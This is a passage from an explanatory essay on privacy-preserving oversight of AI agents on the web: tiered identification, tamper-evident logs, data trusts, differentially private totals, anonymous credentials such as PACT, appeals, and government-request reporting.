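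Overseeing only a list of dangerous services would miss plenty of harm. A thief who tries 200 stolen cards at 200 airlines doesn't need access to pathogens, and the list would probably not have included Hugging Face.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, a company that sells proof that a user is human, proposed a more flexible version in November 2026. Biometric Update describes four levels of identification that a site could ask for, depending on the risk:

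| Level | What the site can recognise | A possible use on an airline's site |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent | Searching for fares |
| Session | One continuous visit | Holding a seat for an hour |
| Account | The same user on later visits | Changing a booking |
| Unique | The same person everywhere, through a government ID or a credential such as World ID | Claiming a large refund |

The uses in the last column are illustrations. The proposal has no timetable, and Rijo points out that the coalition behind it has not named its members. Its main weakness is that each site chooses the level. A site gains from knowing more about its visitors, who bear most of the loss of privacy, so an airline might demand the "unique" level for a €30 ticket. Tools for Humanity, which makes World ID, would also benefit if sites asked for more than they need.

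### Logs in someone else's hands

The law or a standard could leave information about an agent's actions with someone who has no wish to search it, instead of reducing how much is collected. The simplest choice is the user. *Right to History* (2026) describes PunkGo, software that records an agent's actions on the user's own computer in a form that exposes later edits.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry usually contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who changes one entry also has to change every later one. The user's computer can regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, who learns nothing about the log's contents. If a court later orders the user to hand over the log, an investigator can recompute the fingerprints and compare them with the outsider's copies to check whether the log was altered.

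This exposes changes to what the agent recorded, but not actions it never recorded. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an investigator can test whether a log is complete only by comparing it with a second record that the agent doesn't write. An airline's booking system provides one for a plane ticket. If an agent sent harmful messages through a service that keeps no records, there may be nothing to compare the log with.

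PunkGo also aims to protect a user's history from an untrustworthy agent. An investigator worries instead that the user is untrustworthy, and a guilty user can delete the whole log. The outsider's fingerprint would prove that a log had existed, which might support a penalty for destroying it, but it would not recover the evidence.

A data trust could prevent this. In the version that Chan and colleagues mention, users, or representatives who answer to them, decide who may use the data. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence set out the idea in 2019 as an alternative to applying one set of rules to everyone's data. For agents, the deployer could encrypt each log and divide the key among five trustees, so that any three together could decrypt the log. A police force investigating a fraud would have to name the user, the dates and its reason. The trustees, or an independent adjudicator, would then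 release only those records.

A data trust could hold agents' logs, with trustees deciding on each request for a particular person's records. This would prevent a government or a curious employee from searching millions of logs at once, but it would also slow down an investigator who needs records within an hour to stop a scam. It would not detect patterns across users, such as twenty pricing agents colluding, because the trustees would only consider requests about particular people. If most deployers chose the same trust, its trustees would themselves become a powerful operator. No data trust appears to hold agents' logs yet, so nobody knows how often trustees would refuse a request from the police.

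### A total in place of the records

Many investigators don't need individual logs. Chan and colleagues propose limiting how many records a party can see as well as how detailed they are. A party might see all the records, only those that match an approved search, or only specific ones it has good reason to request. A regulator could start with totals, notice that one deployer's agents overspend far more than other deployers' agents, and then ask for named records from a few of that deployer's customers.

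*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) includes people affected by somebody else's agent, whom such schemes often leave out. For example, a job applicant rejected by a recruitment agent would see only the action that concerned her, the claimed reason for it, the company responsible and what she could do about it.

Records can still reveal personal facts after names are removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. More than a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. Zaman and Garimella deleted messages in which people stated their age, gender or country, then used a language model to infer those facts from the rest. The model correctly inferred the traits of people who fitted the patterns it had learned, but assigned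 the wrong traits to others. Agents' logs would probably be at least as revealing, since they also record purchases and appointments.

Even an exact total can reveal information about one person. Suppose that 10,000 people use an AI travel agent, and a regulator asks how many customers' budgets the agent exceeded in November. The answer is 312. Someone who already knows the outcome for every customer except Ana can count 311 exceeded budgets and infer from the total that the agent exceeded hers too.

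Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random number to the total before anyone sees it. The usual choice for a count is noise from a Laplace distribution, in which small numbers are much likelier than large ones. A parameter ε (epsilon) sets how much noise to add:

```
released total = true total + noise,   noise ~ Laplace(scale 1/ε)

Pr(released total | Ana's record included)
        ≤  e^ε × Pr(released total | Ana's record left out)
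```

The same inequality holds with the two cases swapped. It works because one person can change this count by at most 1. With ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time.

Suppose the deployer releases 309. The regulator still learns that about 3% of customers had the problem. The snoop learns very little, because 309 is only e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if the true total is 311 as if it is 312. If he started with even odds, he should now put the chance that Ana stayed within her budget at 62%, though in fact she did not. No other released number could have moved his estimate further from even odds.

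The protection weakens with each question the deployer answers. If the deployer answers ten questions about the same people, each with ε = 0.5, the limit on what an attacker can learn rises from a factor of 1.65 to as much as e^5, or 148. Somebody has to count the questions and eventually stop answering. Noise also distorts totals more for small groups. If an agent has eight users in a rare language, a total that could be off by 6 is useless.

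Google has used a more elaborate version. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that groups chatbot conversations by topic and summarizes each group, with differential privacy throughout. In tests, an attack meant to reveal whether a given conversation was in the data recovered little. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) then applied the system to image requests to Google's Nano Banana, so that the researchers could study trends without viewing individual conversations. This is good evidence that the method works on real data. But differential privacy limits only what a deployer discloses. Google still held the original conversations, and an outsider has to trust whoever adds the noise.

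### Proving a fact without giving a name

A site often doesn't need anyone's name to stop abuse. An airline may only need to know that an agent acts for a real customer and won't send 10,000 requests a minute. Anonymous credentials can prove these facts without revealing anything else.

Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google and others are designing such a system, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Mozilla's *PACT* explains the steps. Suppose the traveller pays for a newspaper subscription, which a bot operator couldn't cheaply buy in bulk. The newspaper acts as an "anchor" and gives her browser an endorsement. When her agent first visits the airline, it spends the endorsement along with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows the airline that one of the anchors it trusts issued the endorsement, but not which one.

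In return, the airline issues its own credential, which contains a hidden counter. At each visit, the airline learns whether the counter is above a threshold and can raise or lower the counter, but it never sees the exact value and can't link one visit to the next. If the agent misbehaves, the airline declines to renew the credential.

Rescorla and Barnes apply a similar method to companies that run bots. An anchor might check that a deployer is a registered company. The site would then learn that a company approved by this anchor is calling, but not which one. This would solve much of the problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon could limit how fast shopping agents work, but could not use the credential to block Perplexity while admitting other deployers. It could still reject all of the anchor's credentials, or recognise Perplexity's agent by its behaviour.

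Anonymity prevents a considerable amount of oversight. Rescorla and Barnes say their method can't support, among other things, lists of blocked bots or audits of how a particular bot behaves. Someone who registers cheaply under several names can collect several credentials. Attempts to log in with stolen passwords also become harder to spot, and the thief with 200 cards would look like 200 unrelated customers.

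Sites could catch a user who misbehaves across several airlines by sharing one "moderator", the party that keeps the counters. Bad behaviour at one airline would then reduce his access at the others. Mozilla acknowledges that this gives one moderator influence over many sites, but responds that each site chooses its moderator and can change it. That helps, although site owners who never change Cloudflare's default settings may not change their moderator either.

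Hiding the anchor also makes the problem of the laxest certifier worse. An airline that can't tell a bank's endorsement from a free email provider's can, in practice, give new visitors only as much access as the weakest anchor justifies, though it can later raise the limit for those who behave well. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which the system would add up to score each anchor without exposing any visitor.

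Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes the tradeoff as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two". One way around this is to let someone identify an anonymous user when there is good cause. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2025 that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and disclose it for legal action. China's system splits knowledge of the user's identity between two agencies. Both arrangements make it possible to find a thief, but they depend on whoever holds the identity refusing bad requests.

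Parts of this technology are in wide use. Cloudflare has accepted anonymous tokens under an earlier standard, Privacy Pass, since 2019. It now handles billions a day, mostly for services that hide users' network addresses. Apple has issued its own tokens since 2022, but only to devices whose software it controls, which makes Apple a gatekeeper. Cloudflare's *ACT Demo* shows the counter working. PACT is still a design. Cloudflare announced it in June 2026 with the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox but gave no launch date, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*.

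A critic on rud.is (2026) expects PACT to create a "trust oligopoly" that shuts out legitimate traffic with no anchor to vouch for it, such as web archives, security researchers and people who use less common browsers. The critic also expects people to collect endorsements in bulk and sell them, which would push anchors towards accepting only approved hardware. Mozilla replies that a visitor without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, so nobody would be worse off than today. But Mozilla's own argument for PACT is that bots now solve CAPTCHAs better than people do, which weakens this reply. Cloudflare concedes that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties", and sites will have little reason to keep offering CAPTCHAs or account creation as alternatives once most visitors have credentials.

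### Reasons, appeals and an outside reviewer

Any system for recognizing agents will sometimes refuse an honest one, and currently a refused agent usually gets no explanation. Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that when a site blocks a network address, the people behind it don't know why or what they should change.

Under a better procedure, a network intermediary that wanted to remove a start-up's booking agent from its approved list would have to give a reason, such as "over 100 requests a second on 3 December", along with a contact and a deadline for its own reply. The start-up could answer that one customer caused the traffic and that it has suspended him. If the intermediary still wanted to remove the agent, a reviewer who works for neither company would decide. Except in emergencies, the agent would stay on the list until then, because a small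 company might go out of business while it waited.

Requiring a gatekeeper to give a reason for each refusal that a reviewer could check limits refusals that serve its own interests. It also provides a formal way to challenge decisions, which Gamba and colleagues found missing from private forums. However, it takes staff time and weakens security somewhat, because an attacker can learn from a precise reason which limit to stay under. Operators could give full reasons only to deployers that identify themselves.

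Anonymity makes appeals difficult. If an airline stops renewing an anonymous credential, nobody can look up what its holder did. The holder would have to either give up her anonymity to contest the decision or start again with a new endorsement.

The Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity proposal raises a similar difficulty. When a site reports an abusive user, the deployer has to act against that person, and Cloudflare plans to ask deployers for evidence of such controls before it grants them verified status. This is a sensible way to avoid punishing all of an agent's users for one person's conduct. But if an airline reports a traveller by mistake, she could lose the use of her agent everywhere, so the deployer would also need an appeals process.

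The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial model. It requires online platforms to tell users why they removed a post or suspended an account, and requires larger platforms to handle complaints. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Nobody has built an equivalent for agents that a website or network blocks.

### Counting government requests

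Outsiders also need to know how often governments use the oversight infrastructure. The US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for years before the public found out. Chan and colleagues suggest that operators disclose what they collect and how often governments ask for it. Google has published counts of government requests for its users' data since 2010, and many other technology companies have done the same.

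For agents, a count of government requests would not be enough, because one order can cover a single traveller or everyone who used an agent to book a flight to Lisbon. A useful report would also give the number of people affected, the number of requests the operator refused, and the number of agents it blocked because an official asked it to. The number of blocked agents matters because a government can exclude a deployer without obtaining any data.

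Reporting interferes little with oversight, since a yearly total doesn't warn a suspect. But it reveals abuse only after the fact, and governments can forbid it. American companies may report national security requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. An operator could also leave out informal pressure, which produces no document to count.

### Where law has to come in

Companies can adopt most of these designs without waiting for legislation, but they are less likely to adopt the ones that reduce their own power.

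| Design | Can it start as a voluntary standard? | What a law would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers that users attach | Yes | Little, perhaps lower liability for users who adopt them |
| Several certifiers or registries | Yes | A duty on dominant networks to consider agents listed elsewhere |
| Identifiers only for high risks | Partly, because each site can choose | Limits on demanding more identification than a task needs |
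| Logs with users or trustees | Yes, for users who want it | Who may obtain a log, on what grounds, and penalties for destroying one |
| Noisy totals | Yes | A duty to publish them, and someone to check the calculation |
| Anonymous credentials | Yes | A guaranteed route for people whom no anchor will vouch for |
| Reasons, appeals and review | Only weakly, since the operator can ignore the outcome | Binding decisions and deadlines |
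| Counts of government requests | Yes | Permission to publish them in full |

Legal backing matters most for appeals, because an operator that sets up its own review panel can also overrule or abolish it. A contract could prevent this, but a rejected deployer often has no contract with the operator.

Regulators could also require interoperability, the ability of rival systems to work together, since a dominant network has little reason to accept a competitor's registry. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already obliges WhatsApp to exchange messages with smaller services that ask for it. A law on agents could similarly oblige a dominant network to publish its criteria and apply them equally to every agent, whichever registry lists it. This would be better than making the network accept every registry, which would let the laxest one decide who gets in. The network could still turn away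 a registry that approves anyone who pays, but it would have to show the reviewer that its own partners meet the same criteria.
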